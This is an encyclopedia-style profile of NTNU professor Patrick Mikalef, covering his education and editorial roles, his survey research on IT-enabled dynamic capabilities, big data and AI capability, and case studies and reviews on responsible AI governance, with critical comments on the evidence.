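# Patrick Mikalef: career and research on AI in organizations

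## Education, academic posts and editorial work

Patrick Mikalef is a professor of data science and information systems at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. He studies what organizations need in order to gain from data and artificial intelligence (AI), and how they should govern AI. Norwegian records also spell his first name "Patrik".

Information systems is the academic field that studies how people and organizations use computing. If a firm buys a program that forecasts demand, a researcher in this field wants to know whether the firm's buyers act on the forecasts and whether the firm earns more as a result, while a computer scientist may want to know how accurate the forecasts are. Mikalef works mostly on the strategic side of the field. In *Dynamic Capabilities in Information Systems Research*, a lecture at the Vienna University of Economics and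 Business, Mikalef (2017) described its fundamental question as how firms can achieve and sustain a competitive advantage from their investments in information technology (IT). His answers draw on two theories from business strategy research.

### The resource-based view and dynamic capabilities

The resource-based view is the theory that a firm's lasting advantage comes from resources that rivals lack and cannot easily obtain. It assumes that firms differ in their skills and other resources, and that these resources do not move between firms, at least in the short run. A supermarket chain's tills and stock software give it no lasting advantage, because rivals can order the same ones. Fifteen years of loyalty-card records, and a buying team that has learned to read them, are much harder to copy. The chain would still lose this advantage if every rival had such records, or if one could hire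 the whole team.

Dynamic capabilities are a firm's ability to rearrange its resources and skills as its environment changes. The same chain, even with the best records in the country, can lose its customers when they start to order groceries by phone if it doesn't notice the shift early, turn some shops into packing centres and retrain the staff. David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen proposed the theory in 1997, and Nayernia (2025), in *Dynamic Capabilities Theory*, says it developed from the resource-based view. In the Vienna lecture Mikalef listed five routines that make up the ability: sensing, coordinating, learning, integrating and reconfiguring. He distinguished these from ordinary capabilities, such as running the tills efficiently. A firm can acquire ordinary capabilities through consultants or training, but it has to build dynamic ones itself.

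Unless the ability is broken into routines, the theory risks being circular. If the only evidence that a firm has a dynamic capability is that it adapted well, the capability can't explain why it adapted well. Researchers can ask managers about routines separately from the firm's results.

Strategy scholars also disagreed about when the ability to rearrange resources is valuable. Much of the early work placed its value in highly uncertain markets, while Kathleen Eisenhardt and Jeffrey Martin argued in 2000 that it can matter in calmer ones too. Scholars also disagreed about how it improves performance. Early studies looked for a direct effect, while later ones, including Mikalef's, favoured an indirect effect, in which the ability helps only through the new arrangement of resources. On that account, the supermarket benefits from its talent for reorganizing only through its packing centres.

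In *Dynamic Capabilities in Information Systems Research*, Steininger, Mikalef and colleagues (2021) observed that dynamic capabilities had gained prominence in information systems over twenty years as an explanation of competitive advantage in turbulent environments. But the field had no synthesis of its own studies on the subject, so they set out to provide one.

### Education and doctoral thesis

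Mikalef earned a B.Sc. in informatics at the Ionian University in Greece and an M.Sc. in business informatics at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, then returned to the Ionian University for a Ph.D. in IT strategy, according to NTNU's *Patrick Mikalef*. His early papers cover a wider range of topics than his later ones. The first entry in the computer-science bibliography *Patrick Mikalef* is a 2011 conference paper on why European hospitals adopt IT, and studies of shopping and word of mouth on social media follow. The first title to mention IT-enabled dynamic capabilities dates from 2014.

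Mikalef's thesis was titled *IT-enabled dynamic capabilities: antecedents and impact on competitive advantage*. OpenArchives.gr's *Department of Informatics*, a listing of the Ionian department's work, dates it to 2015 and classifies it under both economics and computer science. Mikalef uses "IT-enabled dynamic capabilities" to mean a firm's ability to use its IT, together with its other resources, to deal with a fast-changing business environment. The "antecedents" are the factors that help a firm develop that ability.

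Two years later, in Vienna, he divided the research problem into three questions: how to measure the ability, whether it is valuable to firms (and through what mechanisms and under what conditions), and what helps it form. Measurement has to come first because a firm's accounts don't show its capacity for change. Mikalef wrote survey questions for each of the five routines and had a panel of five academics and four executives judge them. He dropped the weaker questions and tested the rest on 17 Greek companies before surveying firms on a larger scale.

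Mikalef later worked with two people from his Ionian years. Adamantia Pateli, of the Ionian University, wrote with him on IT-enabled dynamic capabilities in 2016 and 2020, and co-authored the review with Steininger. Ilias Pappas completed a doctorate on the role of emotions in online shopping in the same department and year as Mikalef, and became one of his most frequent co-authors and co-editors.

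### NTNU and the CADENT fellowship

An individual fellowship from the European Union, CADENT ("Competitive Advantage for the Data-driven Enterprise"), supported Mikalef's postdoctoral research in Trondheim. It was part of the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the EU programme that pays researchers to work in another country or sector. The fellowship came from the 2015 call for proposals, and Mikalef dated the project to 2016–2019.

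CADENT was about big data, which is data so large in volume, so varied and arriving so fast that firms need new techniques to handle it. According to the project description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, techniques for storing and analysing data had advanced quickly, but there was little understanding of how organizations had to change to use them. The project therefore aimed to explain how firms exploit big data successfully and how this improves their competitive performance. This meant identifying which decisions call for such data in different industries and under different strategies, and studying the people, technology, management and relationships behind good data-driven decisions. The project combined case studies and action research, in which the researcher works with an organization on a practical problem, with other qualitative and quantitative methods. It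 was to end with a set of guidelines for companies.

This is close to the thesis question, but about a newer technology. Any company can buy database software, so the software alone should give no lasting advantage, and the research has to look at what the company builds around it. The grant is worded as a question about how big data improves performance, which assumes that it does. That is normal in a proposal, but it leaves open how often firms spend heavily on data and gain nothing.

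By December 2017 Mikalef had surveyed companies in Norway and Greece and completed 28 case studies based on heads of IT in several countries. He had added organizational inertia, the rules firms set for handling information, and how findings from data feed into strategy to his research topics. He was also planning a regular monitor of big data in Norway, with feedback twice a year, to identify front-runners and laggards and compare their performance.

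Mikalef began working on AI as CADENT was ending. The first titles on the subject in NTNU's list of his publications date from 2019. One proposes a theoretical framework for an AI capability, and another examines AI in Norwegian municipalities. His short NTNU biography does not yet list AI among his interests. It gives them as the strategic use of information systems and the business value of IT "in turbulent environments", a description that fits his thesis equally well.

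Mikalef stayed at NTNU's Department of Computer Science after the fellowship. He is a professor in its research unit for information systems and human–computer interaction, according to NTNU's *Information Systems and Computer Human Interaction*. The unit's subjects include the development and use of information systems, user experience, health informatics and digital government. Doctoral candidates there have published with him, including Dorthea Vatn on explainable AI and Julia Staszczak on blockchain.

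John Krogstie, a professor of information systems, heads the unit and is one of Mikalef's closest collaborators. The two share more than thirty entries in NTNU's list, from 2016 to 2023. They began with big data, publishing a research framework in 2016, a literature review in 2017, and then several studies of whether skill in analysing data helps firms innovate and compete. In 2021 they turned to AI, reviewing its business value and, with Emmanouil Papagiannidis, studying how firms govern it. They also edited conference proceedings and journal issues together.

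Both spellings of Mikalef's name appear in the same list. Most entries up to 2021 have "Patrick", those from 2022 use both, and nearly all later ones have "Patrik", so a search under one spelling will miss a good part of his work. The bibliography *Patrick Mikalef* lists at least 142 papers from 2011 to 2025, but it covers computer science and leaves out his articles in management journals such as the *Journal of Business Research*, so the full number is higher.

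### SINTEF Digital

Mikalef has also held a post at SINTEF Digital, the digital technology division of SINTEF. SINTEF is an independent Norwegian research institute, based in Trondheim, that does contract research for companies and public bodies. Inforte's *Mikalef, Patrick*, an undated speaker page from a Finnish programme of seminars for IT researchers, lists him as a senior research scientist there and a professor at NTNU.

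It is less clear whether he still holds the SINTEF position. The biography on his NTNU profile matches the Inforte text almost sentence for sentence but omits the mention of SINTEF. That could mean that he has left, or only that nobody added it. SINTEF has a staff page for him, with publications up to 2025. An employer's own page is better evidence than an omission elsewhere, so the link probably lasted at least into 2025, though such pages sometimes stay up after someone leaves. Recent joint work also supports this. The Norwegian version of his NTNU profile, *Patrick Mikalef*, lists two talks from 2025, one on the ethical challenges of AI assistants and one on assessing ethical risks of AI in practice. SINTEF lists both talks as well. One of his partners in them was Hans Yngvar Torvatn, a co-author since 2019.

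Both institutions supported *Digital Transformation in Norwegian Enterprises*, which he edited with his NTNU colleague Elena Parmiggiani (Mikalef and Parmiggiani, 2022). The book contains seven case studies, four from private industry and three from the public sector, and the two editors wrote the opening and closing chapters. They argue that a country's circumstances strongly shape how its organizations adopt digital technology. In Norway, these include advanced oil, hydropower and fish-farming industries, a large public sector and a workforce with a high level of technical education.

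Several of the cases bear on what a firm needs besides the technology, the question Mikalef had been asking since his thesis. At NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, which administers about a third of the national budget, the IT department stopped outsourcing its software and began developing it in-house. Hulda Brastad Bernhardt, who wrote that chapter, describes how technical systems, working methods and organizational structure changed together. At a shipyard in Stord, where researchers collected data from 500 people about a new mobile application, training and follow-up mattered after the launch, as did the internet connection. These cases fit the view that buying a tool is the easy part. However, the seven cases were chosen from one wealthy country, and the editors themselves argue that national context matters, so the lessons may not apply in other countries.

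### Editorial work and conferences

Inforte also lists Mikalef as a senior editor of the *European Journal of Information Systems*, where the editors decide on submissions jointly. The associate editor is usually the expert on a paper's subject and method, while a senior editor has to handle a broad range of topics, some well outside their specialty. Mikalef's writing for the journal includes two editorials on responsible AI.

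Mikalef has more often been a guest editor. Guest editors invite papers for all or part of a journal issue on a single theme, oversee the reviews and usually write an introduction setting out what other researchers should study next. His first such issues were about big data, in *Information Systems and e-Business Management* and then *Information & Management*. In 2021 he introduced a special section on AI and business value in the *International Journal of Information Management*, with Pappas, Krogstie, Letizia Jaccheri and Nripendra Rana. In 2024 and 2025 he, Arpan Kumar Kar and others edited a two-part special issue of *Decision Support Systems* on the metaverse, or shared virtual worlds in which people meet, work and trade. His underlying question has stayed steady, though the themes changed with the technologies that businesses were excited about.

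His largest conference role was at I3E 2019, the eighteenth conference on e-business, e-services and e-society of the International Federation for Information Processing, held in Trondheim on 18–20 September. He edited the proceedings, *Digital Transformation for a Sustainable Society in the 21st Century*, with Pappas, Krogstie, Jaccheri, Yogesh Dwivedi and Matti Mäntymäki. A second volume in 2020 collected papers from the workshops. Mikalef also presented his study of AI in Norwegian municipalities at the conference, and he later worked with Zacharoula Papamitsiou to map how research at I3E had developed since 2001. In 2021 he edited the proceedings of the twelfth Scandinavian Conference on Information Systems with Parmiggiani and Alexander Moltubakk Kempton.

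## Surveys and experiments on data, AI and performance

Most of Mikalef's quantitative evidence comes from questionnaires in which managers describe their own organizations. He wrote the earliest with Adamantia Pateli to find out whether firms that are good at using IT to adapt also outperform their competitors. In *Developing and Validating a Measurement Instrument of IT-Enabled Dynamic Capabilities* (2016), they set out to define that ability precisely and measure it.

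### Choosing the questions

They gathered candidate questions from earlier studies, from definitions of the concept and from expert suggestions. In the Vienna lecture Mikalef described how the panel of nine then judged them. Each expert rated how important a question was to its routine, such as sensing or learning: 1 for not relevant, 2 for important and 3 for essential. The content validity ratio turns these ratings into one number per question:

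CVR = (Ne − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the size of the panel and Ne is the number of experts who call the question essential. The ratio is 1 if all the experts do, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. On a panel of nine, a question that eight experts call essential scores (8 − 4.5)/4.5, or 0.78, which is the minimum passing score for a panel of that size. If only seven call it essential, the question scores 0.56 and fails, even if the other two think it "important".

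Six questions were dropped: two on sensing, two on coordinating, and one each on integrating and reconfiguring. This kind of check shows that experts think the questions fit the concept, but not that IT directors will answer them accurately.

### The surveys of 274 and 322 firms

This work uses two similar survey samples. For the smaller one, Mikalef contacted 1,300 firms from the ICAP business directory between January and May 2015 and offered each a personalized report in return. He received 291 replies, 274 of them usable. The larger survey, run between December 2014 and September 2015, produced 322 usable replies from 1,500 firms. Both have a response rate of about 21%. Because the surveys drew on the same directory and their dates overlap, many firms may be in both samples, so the results shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

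Senior managers gave almost nine in ten of the replies to the larger survey. They rated their firm's performance against the competition on ten indicators, from 1 (much weaker) to 7 (much stronger).

Mikalef and his co-authors analysed both samples with partial least squares structural equation modelling (PLS-SEM), a statistical method for estimating links between concepts that are each measured by several survey questions. The software first combined a firm's answers about each routine, such as sensing, into one score. It then combined the five routine scores into a score for IT-enabled dynamic capabilities and estimated how strongly that score was associated with the performance score. To judge whether a link could be due to chance, the researchers drew thousands of new samples from their data (5,000 in the 322-firm study) and checked how much the estimate varied.

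In the 322-firm study, the link from IT-enabled dynamic capabilities to competitive performance was 0.514, meaning that a firm one standard deviation above average on the capability tended to be about half a standard deviation above average on performance. The model accounted for 29.7% of the variation in performance between firms, which is a lot for a survey of this kind but leaves most of it unexplained.

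In the same study, firms scored higher on the capability if they had a flexible IT architecture, meaning systems whose parts they can add, change or remove without disturbing the rest. This link had a coefficient of 0.650 and was slightly stronger where business units, rather than a central IT department, made the decisions about IT. The paper attributes a rise in the explained variation in the capability, from 43.2% to 56.9%, to that interaction, but a rise of this size is hard to reconcile with the interaction's coefficient of only 0.083.

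*Information technology-enabled dynamic capabilities and their indirect effect on competitive performance* (Mikalef and Pateli, 2017), which used the smaller sample, found that the capability may improve performance indirectly by increasing two kinds of agility, as Mikalef's theory predicts. These are improving products quickly as customers' needs shift and adjusting internal processes quickly when demand changes.

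The results on the business environment fit the theory less well. In the 322-firm study, an algorithm split the companies into two groups based on differences in the links, and the link to performance was stronger in one (0.514) than in the other (0.422). Mikalef and his co-authors had expected fast change, hostile conditions and variety to strengthen the links. Only variety, for example in a firm's customers or in the kinds of competition it faces, distinguished the groups. That's awkward for a theory developed around fast-changing markets. They suggest that IT-based capabilities are particularly useful for making sense of large amounts of information, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

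### Looking for combinations with fsQCA

A coefficient describes only the general tendency across firms. To find the firms that depart from it, Mikalef and Pateli also analyzed the 274 replies with fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA), a method for finding combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome.

The researcher first turns each score into a degree of membership in a set. Mikalef used three thresholds on the seven-point scale. A firm that scores 6 on dynamic capabilities is fully in the set of capable firms, a firm that scores 4.5 is half in, and a firm that scores 3 is fully out. The software then searches for combinations of conditions, such as "capable, in an unpredictable market, with few hostile rivals", under which firms nearly always perform well. Several different combinations can lead to the same success. The causes of failure also don't have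 to be the reverse of the causes of success. A strong capability may help firms in one setting without its absence ruining firms in another.

In the analysis, the capability was valuable under several mixtures of uncertainty, including milder ones. However, the thresholds are a judgement, and other reasonable ones could produce other combinations. A manager who ticks 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, throughout puts the firm nearer "out" than "in", which makes some allowance for managers who flatter their own companies.

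### Big data in Norway and Greece

The CADENT surveys used the same approach to study big data analytics capability, a firm's ability to combine the data, technology and skills it needs to learn from big data. Mikalef approached the 500 largest companies in Norway and got 202 replies, a much higher response rate than in 2015. He collected another 175 replies from Greek companies. Heads of IT and IT managers answered in both countries.

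Norwegian firms with stronger analytics capabilities tended to have better competitive performance, but the link was indirect. These firms reported stronger dynamic capabilities, which were associated with stronger marketing and technological capabilities, and those in turn were associated with better performance. No clear direct link between analytics and performance remained once the model included these intermediate steps, a result statisticians call full mediation. For example, a retailer that learns from its data that customers want smaller packs has to change the packs before it can earn anything from that knowledge.

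In 2019, Mikalef, Boura, Lekakos and John Krogstie found a similar pattern for innovation in the Greek data, with dynamic capabilities fully mediating the link from analytics to both incremental innovation (improving what a firm already sells) and radical innovation. Here a fast-changing environment did strengthen the link between dynamic capabilities and incremental innovation. Variety in the environment strengthened the link from analytics to dynamic capabilities.

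Two more papers used the same datasets to study combinations of resources and circumstances. *Big data analytics and firm performance*, by the same four authors, combined the 175 Greek replies with three case studies and found that the importance of each resource depended on the firm's context. *Examining the interplay between big data analytics and contextual factors* applied fsQCA to the 202 Norwegian replies to see which mixes of resources and circumstances go with better processes. Both papers are useful evidence against the idea that one approach suits all firms. But four papers from two surveys are weaker evidence than four papers from separate surveys, because any flaw in a survey affects every paper that uses it.

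### AI capability

Mikalef applied the same reasoning to AI with two colleagues at SINTEF Digital, Siw Olsen Fjørtoft and Hans Yngvar Torvatn. In *Developing an Artificial Intelligence Capability* (2019), they argued that firms will see little return on AI unless they develop an AI capability, meaning the ability to select, combine and use the resources that AI requires, including data, skills and coordination. They sorted those resources into three types that strategy researchers already used.

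- **Tangible resources** are data and the technology to process it, such as cloud services, fast processors and company networks. The authors stress the quality of the data and the ability to combine it from several sources.
- **Human resources** are the skills to build and train AI systems, and managers' ability to see which business problems AI could help with. The authors also cite forecasts of new jobs, such as "explainers", who make AI systems clear to business leaders.
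- **Intangible resources** are a culture open to AI and the habit of learning as an organization. A survey they cite found cultural resistance to be one of the main barriers to adopting AI.

They expected the capability to benefit automation, decision support, marketing and innovation. The paper contains no original data. They based their argument on the resource-based view and a literature they called fragmented and scarce, and named a questionnaire as the next step.

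Mikalef wrote that questionnaire with Manjul Gupta of Florida International University. In 2016 Gupta and Joey George had used the resource-based view to classify the resources behind big data analytics, an approach similar to Mikalef's. *Artificial intelligence capability* (Mikalef and Gupta, 2021) lists eight resources under the same three types. The tangible ones are data, technology, and basic resources such as time and money. The human ones are technical skills and business skills. The intangible ones are coordination between departments, the capacity to change the organization, and willingness to take risks.

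A firm's AI capability in this scheme combines all eight, so a company with excellent data scientists but departments that refuse to share data would score only moderately. The scheme gives managers something to act on. But coordination, willingness to change and money would help with almost any large project, not just AI ones, so a high score may partly reflect that a company is well run.

Mikalef and Gupta tested the questionnaire against organizational creativity and firm performance, and found that higher AI capability was associated with higher levels of both. They interpreted this as cause and effect. The abstract of *Artificial intelligence capability* concludes that the capability "results in" increased creativity and performance. *Four non-tech conditions for AI to improve performance*, an article on the study from the business school ESCP, makes a stronger claim, describing drivers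 that "guarantee" a positive impact.

Some of the advice to managers, as ESCP quotes it, goes further than a correlation can support. The authors call coordination between departments a necessary condition. Establishing that would require looking for firms that succeed with AI without such coordination and finding hardly any. They also recommend bold, risky projects because these have worked in many successful cases. Successful cases alone can't justify that advice, because they leave out firms that took the same risks and failed.

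### Municipalities

Mikalef, Gupta, Fjørtoft and Torvatn then joined four other researchers to study local government in Norway, Germany and Finland. The team published two surveys in *Government Information Quarterly*. The earlier one, *Enabling AI capabilities in government agencies* (Mikalef, Lemmer et al., 2022), asked senior technology managers in 91 municipalities what influenced their development of AI capabilities. Five factors mattered: the perceived cost, how innovative the organization was, pressure from government, government incentives and supportive regulation. Pressure from citizens and the perceived value of AI itself did not matter.

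That last result makes more sense if municipalities adopt AI because central government pushes for it and pays for it than if they adopt it because they expect it to help. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but a town that builds an AI system to satisfy a ministry may well end up with one that few people need.

In a later survey, Mikalef, Lemmer and colleagues (2023) studied whether AI capability improves performance. *Examining how AI capabilities can foster organizational performance in public organizations* uses data from 168 municipalities in the same countries and distinguishes three uses of AI. Process automation covers routine work such as handling forms, cognitive insight means finding patterns in data, and cognitive engagement means dealing with people, for example through a chatbot. Municipalities with more AI capability did more of all three. Automation and insight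 were associated with better performance, and engagement was associated with worse performance.

The negative result is the most informative in this line of work because it breaks the pattern of every relationship in the model being positive. If managers had simply rated everything about their organization generously, the result for engagement should have been positive too. The chatbots may have annoyed residents, or the towns that tried them may have been those with overloaded services. The survey predates the spread of chatbots built on large language models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

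### Cause and correlation

Suppose a head of IT gives her company a 6 for AI capability and a 6 for performance. The AI may have made the company successful, but the success may instead have paid for the AI, good management may have produced both, or she may be an optimist who gives everything a 6. A survey of one manager per company, taken once, would show the same correlation in each case. Such a survey also can't establish the order of effects in a mediation model. Mikalef's models place dynamic capabilities between analytics and performance, but that order comes from the theory, since the managers answered all the questions at the same time.

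An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who receives what. Hjelle, Mikalef and colleagues published one in 2024 on dashboard visualizations, the charts and gauges that show managers their company's data. If a researcher assigns the charts at random, the people who see one version differ only by chance from those who see another, so a clear difference in their decisions must come from the charts. But an experiment like this answers a much narrower question. A researcher can't randomly assign firms ten years of clean data or departments that cooperate, and one person's decision in front of a screen is only distantly related to a firm's profits.

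Mikalef and his co-authors check for some of the weaknesses of surveys. In the 322-firm study, they promised anonymity and told respondents to consult colleagues about anything they didn't know well. They also compared early replies with late ones, assuming that late repliers resemble firms that never reply, and found a significant difference on only one of 70 questions. They found no difference in age, size or ownership between firms that replied and firms that didn't.

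They also checked whether a single underlying attitude drove all the answers, and found none that dominated. That test catches only severe cases, so a moderate tilt towards optimism would pass it. They then estimated the model on 212 of the firms and used it to predict the performance of the other 110, where it explained almost as much (28.4% of the variation, against 29.9%). The pattern is therefore stable within the survey, but managers' optimism could have produced it in both groups.

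The authors concede that they can't rule out bias, since their data are the perceptions of one person per firm, and they recommend surveying several people in each firm. In 2017 Mikalef was already planning to pair the answers of heads of IT with those of chief executives, and he suggested studies over time as future research. Paired answers would guard against one respondent's optimism. Repeated surveys could show whether capability rises before performance does, although good management could still cause both.

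### The 2022 review of dynamic capabilities

Measurement is a problem for the whole field. For a review in the 2022 volume of the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems*, Mikalef, Dennis Steininger, Pateli and Ana Ortiz-de-Guinea narrowed 1,799 papers that mentioned dynamic capabilities to 136 that used the idea seriously in information systems research. They checked each paper for three activities that management scholars now treat as the core of the concept: sensing opportunities, seizing them and transforming the organization.

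Of the 131 papers that the reviewers could classify, 94 either used measures that covered none of the three activities or gave too little information to tell. Two studies that both report that dynamic capabilities improve performance may therefore have measured quite different things. The reviewers proposed a minimum definition for later researchers to share.

The reviewers judged that the concept in Mikalef and Pateli's 2017 paper covered all three activities. Mikalef and Pateli were two of the four reviewers, but the five routines do map onto the three activities fairly plainly. Another of the review's criticisms applies more directly to Mikalef's own surveys. In 71 of the papers, IT appears as something that helps a firm develop dynamic capabilities, and most of these treat it as a tool that works as intended. A questionnaire about how flexible a firm's systems are can capture little of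 how people misuse, resist or work around them.

### Tests by other researchers

Several groups have since run surveys on AI capability, and most agree with Mikalef and Gupta. For a doctoral thesis at Brunel University, *Nontechnical and Technical Artificial Intelligence Capability*, Cui (2024) surveyed 206 firms in the Yangtze River Delta that had used AI for more than a year. Cui split AI capability into technical and nontechnical parts and found that both were associated with better performance. *Examining the impact of artificial intelligence capability on dynamic capabilities* reports a survey of 344 public managers in the United Arab Emirates that linked AI capability to dynamic capabilities, creativity and performance.

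Ameen et al. (2024) surveyed managers in China and found that AI capability supported creativity when firms combined it with strategic agility. Rawat and Barnes (2022) analysed 173 survey responses and found that firms with greater AI capability tended to be more agile. They had expected IT ambidexterity, a firm's ability to make good use of its existing technology while trying out new kinds, to explain this link, but it did not. The link between AI capability and good outcomes recurs across countries, but how it works is less certain.

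These studies also rely on what managers report, and because they share this weakness, their agreement is only modest reassurance. Instead of questionnaires, Shah and Cucculelli (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and firm strategies*, used the skills listed on 600,000 Italian LinkedIn profiles to estimate how much AI expertise each of 1,800 manufacturers employed, then compared this with the firms' financial records. Firms with more AI expertise tended to be more productive. The association was stronger in firms that aimed at international markets, and was not statistically significant where the goal was environmental sustainability.

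Managers' optimism can't explain that result, so it supports a link between AI and performance better than another questionnaire would. It is still a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since productive firms can afford to hire AI specialists. It also tests only part of Mikalef and Gupta's idea, because LinkedIn profiles list people's skills but don't show whether a firm's departments cooperate.

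## Case studies, reviews and editorials on governing AI

Mikalef and his colleagues turned to interviews to learn how people in firms build AI systems, check them and argue over them. Surveys can show that firms with more AI capability tend to report better results, but they reveal little about these activities. Most of the interview research is about AI governance, meaning the roles, rules and procedures by which an organization directs and checks its use of AI. Much of it comes from the doctoral research of Emmanouil Papagiannidis, who worked at NTNU from 2020 to 2024 with Mikalef as his main supervisor.

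### Three Norwegian energy firms

In *Toward AI Governance* (2022), Papagiannidis, Enholm and colleagues studied three energy companies in Norway that had used AI for several years. Company A (200 employees) produces hydropower and wind power, Company B (530) produces and distributes renewable energy, and Company C (100) helps customers use less energy. The researchers held 15 interviews of about 55 minutes each and compared the answers with company reports and internal documents.

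They sorted the practices into structural, procedural and relational, a scheme Paul Tallon and others had used for information governance. Structural practices determine who has which responsibilities, resources and access. At Company C, almost everyone could once see all the data. As the company grew, it made employees ask a supervisor for access, although data scientists and developers could still see nearly everything. Company A had no clear roles for managing data, which slowed requests for data.

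Procedural practices are the routine steps for building and checking a system. Company A ran its models in the cloud but kept versions on its own computers, because, as one developer put it, things fail much more often than you would think. After a failure, the developers met colleagues from the rest of the company to work out what had happened. Company C didn't allow changes to its AI just before a big event. All three firms tried to correct bad data at the source instead of cleaning it later.

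Relational practices concern how people work together and learn from each other. The firms put energy experts in charge of AI projects because the developers didn't know the business well enough. They also spent a lot of time explaining AI to staff. At Company A, employees feared that the system would take their jobs, and the chief AI officer held regular meetings to explain why the company still needed their knowledge. At Company B, an employee with 20 years in the job objected to being told how to do it. Others there expected the models to predict things the models couldn't, and training these employees took months.

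This fear was absent at Company C. The researchers suggest this was because the company trained new employees thoroughly and because applicants already knew that it relied on AI. If the second reason matters more, an older company can't get the same result by adding a training course.

Cost was another barrier, and the law prohibited some uses, such as speculating on energy prices. Company A also worried that if it gave an outside software firm its data and knowledge, the firm could build a better product and sell it to Company A's rivals. Company A therefore rented cloud services but wrote the models itself.

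Most of these practices serve reliability and profit. The firms worked mainly with environmental data, and only Company C had serious privacy concerns. A model that forecasts electricity demand isn't used to decide who gets a loan or a job, so the study provides little evidence about discrimination. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and also that all three firms are in one sector and were interviewed at only one point in time.

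The researchers asked for interviewees who held key positions, understood AI well and had helped to develop it, so employees who distrusted the systems appear only in the accounts of people who built or managed those systems. Company A's chief AI officer said the meetings "helped a lot", but the operators might have given a different answer. A manager at Company B said that one cost had fallen from about two million a year to about ten thousand. Without a similar firm that governed its AI badly for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that saving came from governance and how much from the technology.

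### Trading bots and the dark side of AI

The second case study, *Uncovering the dark side of AI-based decision-making* (2023), is about the harmful or unintended effects of AI use, which information systems researchers call "the dark side of AI". Papagiannidis, Mikalef, Kieran Conboy and Rogier van de Wetering studied a Norwegian energy trading firm. Conboy, a professor at the University of Galway in Ireland, also co-supervised Papagiannidis's doctorate and is Mikalef's main co-author on responsible AI.

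The firm used trading bots, programs that trade automatically. An early version of the study drew on eight interviews and the final one on 14. In his thesis, *Responsible AI Governance in practice*, Papagiannidis (2024) says the study focused on how the bots affected relations between traders and AI developers. The researchers grouped the harms under the nature of work, conflicts and their effects, and responsibility.

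One kind of harm can easily lead to another. Suppose a trader who used to decide on every bid now watches a program that a colleague wrote. She may resent him for changing her job. If the program loses money overnight, she can blame his code, and he can blame her for leaving it running. Nobody intended any of this, and a test of the program's accuracy wouldn't have revealed it.

Papagiannidis attributes these harms to a lack of responsible governance, but a single case can't establish that. A firm with excellent rules might have the same quarrels, because its traders' work would change too.

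### What a few cases can show

Case studies can show that something is possible and suggest how it happens. Company C alone refutes the idea that staff always fear AI. But three firms are too few to show how common that fear is, and because Company C differed from the others in size, training and recruitment, the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

In 2026, Mikalef published a case study of AI in the Swedish public sector with Einav Peretz-Andersson, Vinit Parida and Maria Riveiro, according to NTNU. He and Peretz-Andersson had described ongoing research on the subject in 2021. Case studies are useful in the public sector because the municipal surveys did not establish why towns adopt AI, and interviewers can ask the people who made the decision.

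Interviews still depend on what people are willing to tell an outsider. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, avoided this problem by studying a start-up from the inside. Simon Jarvers was its AI governance officer, which gave him unusual access but also a stake in the outcome. The company already held a certificate for its management of AI, but this didn't ensure that its developers knew what the EU's AI Act would require of each product. In a workshop on 14 requirements drawn from the Act, the developers welcomed those that helped users or their own work and saw those meant for outside verification as box-ticking. Interviewing only the managers might have produced a list of policies and missed these reactions.

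### The 2025 review

Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy reviewed the wider literature in *Responsible artificial intelligence governance* (2025). Responsible AI means developing and using AI in line with principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Governments, companies and international bodies have published many lists of such principles. The three authors argue that much less is known about how to apply them when an organization designs, runs, monitors and evaluates a system.

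Their article is a scoping review, which maps what a field has studied and where the gaps are. They define responsible AI governance through the same three kinds of practice as the energy study. Their framework adds the factors that lead organizations to adopt these practices and the effects that follow.

A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications can illustrate the scheme. As a structural practice, the bank could give a named manager the authority to switch the model off. As a procedural practice, it could compare refusal rates for different groups of applicants every month. As a relational practice, it could train its loan officers to explain refusals and to report complaints that seem to follow a pattern. Each practice depends on the others. The monthly comparison is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it, and the manager may never learn of a problem the comparison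 misses unless the loan officers report it.

The three categories are harder to separate in real organizations. In the energy study, Papagiannidis and colleagues classed buying data from several suppliers as relational, although its purpose was to improve the quality of the models. This overlap matters little to a manager who wants a checklist, but more to a researcher who wants to measure each category separately and find out which helps.

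The University of Galway's page for *Responsible artificial intelligence governance* shows 402 citations in the Scopus database, a very high number for an article published in June 2025. Other researchers clearly find the framework useful for organizing their work, but citations don't measure whether organizations that follow it do less harm.

Papagiannidis tested whether responsible governance benefits the organizations themselves. One survey for the thesis covered 144 Nordic firms. Another collected 329 responses, which came from Europe and the United States according to the abstract, but from Scandinavia according to a later chapter. From the larger survey, he concluded that responsible practices improve a firm's reputation, especially if the firm tells the public and its own staff about them.

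That result should worry anyone who wants companies to behave better, because a firm might get much of the benefit just from talking about responsibility. Elsewhere in the thesis, Papagiannidis warns that companies use ethics guidelines to calm the public and to suggest that binding law is unnecessary. A survey of firms can't show how often this happens, since firms that only talk about responsibility have an incentive to describe themselves as responsible.

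### The 2022 editorial

Mikalef and Conboy have also discussed the concepts themselves in two editorials for the *European Journal of Information Systems*, where Mikalef is a senior editor. They wrote the first, *Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and ‘the dark side’ of AI* (2022), with Jenny Eriksson Lundström and Aleš Popovič to introduce a special issue.

The four editors observe that attention tends to follow the latest scandal. In 2016, for example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay less than 24 hours after launch because users had taught it racist and misogynist phrases. The editors want researchers to look for harm before it happens. To guide that search, they ask what could go wrong if an organization ignored each of eight principles: fairness, transparency, accountability, robustness and safety, data governance, compliance with the law, human oversight and societal well-being.

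The editors then dispute three assumptions they see in research on the dark side of technology. One is that harm is abnormal, such as a rare misdiagnosis or a user with perverse aims. They argue that AI can also do damage by enforcing conformity, and that an error built into every decision is worse than an occasional one. This matters because many organizations let AI make routine decisions and have people check only the unusual ones, so nobody reviews the decisions where a systematic error would occur.

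An article in the special issue on Robodebt supports these claims. Robodebt was an Australian government program that automatically calculated and collected supposed welfare overpayments. Its routine operation, rather than a rare malfunction, caused severe distress to citizens and agency staff.

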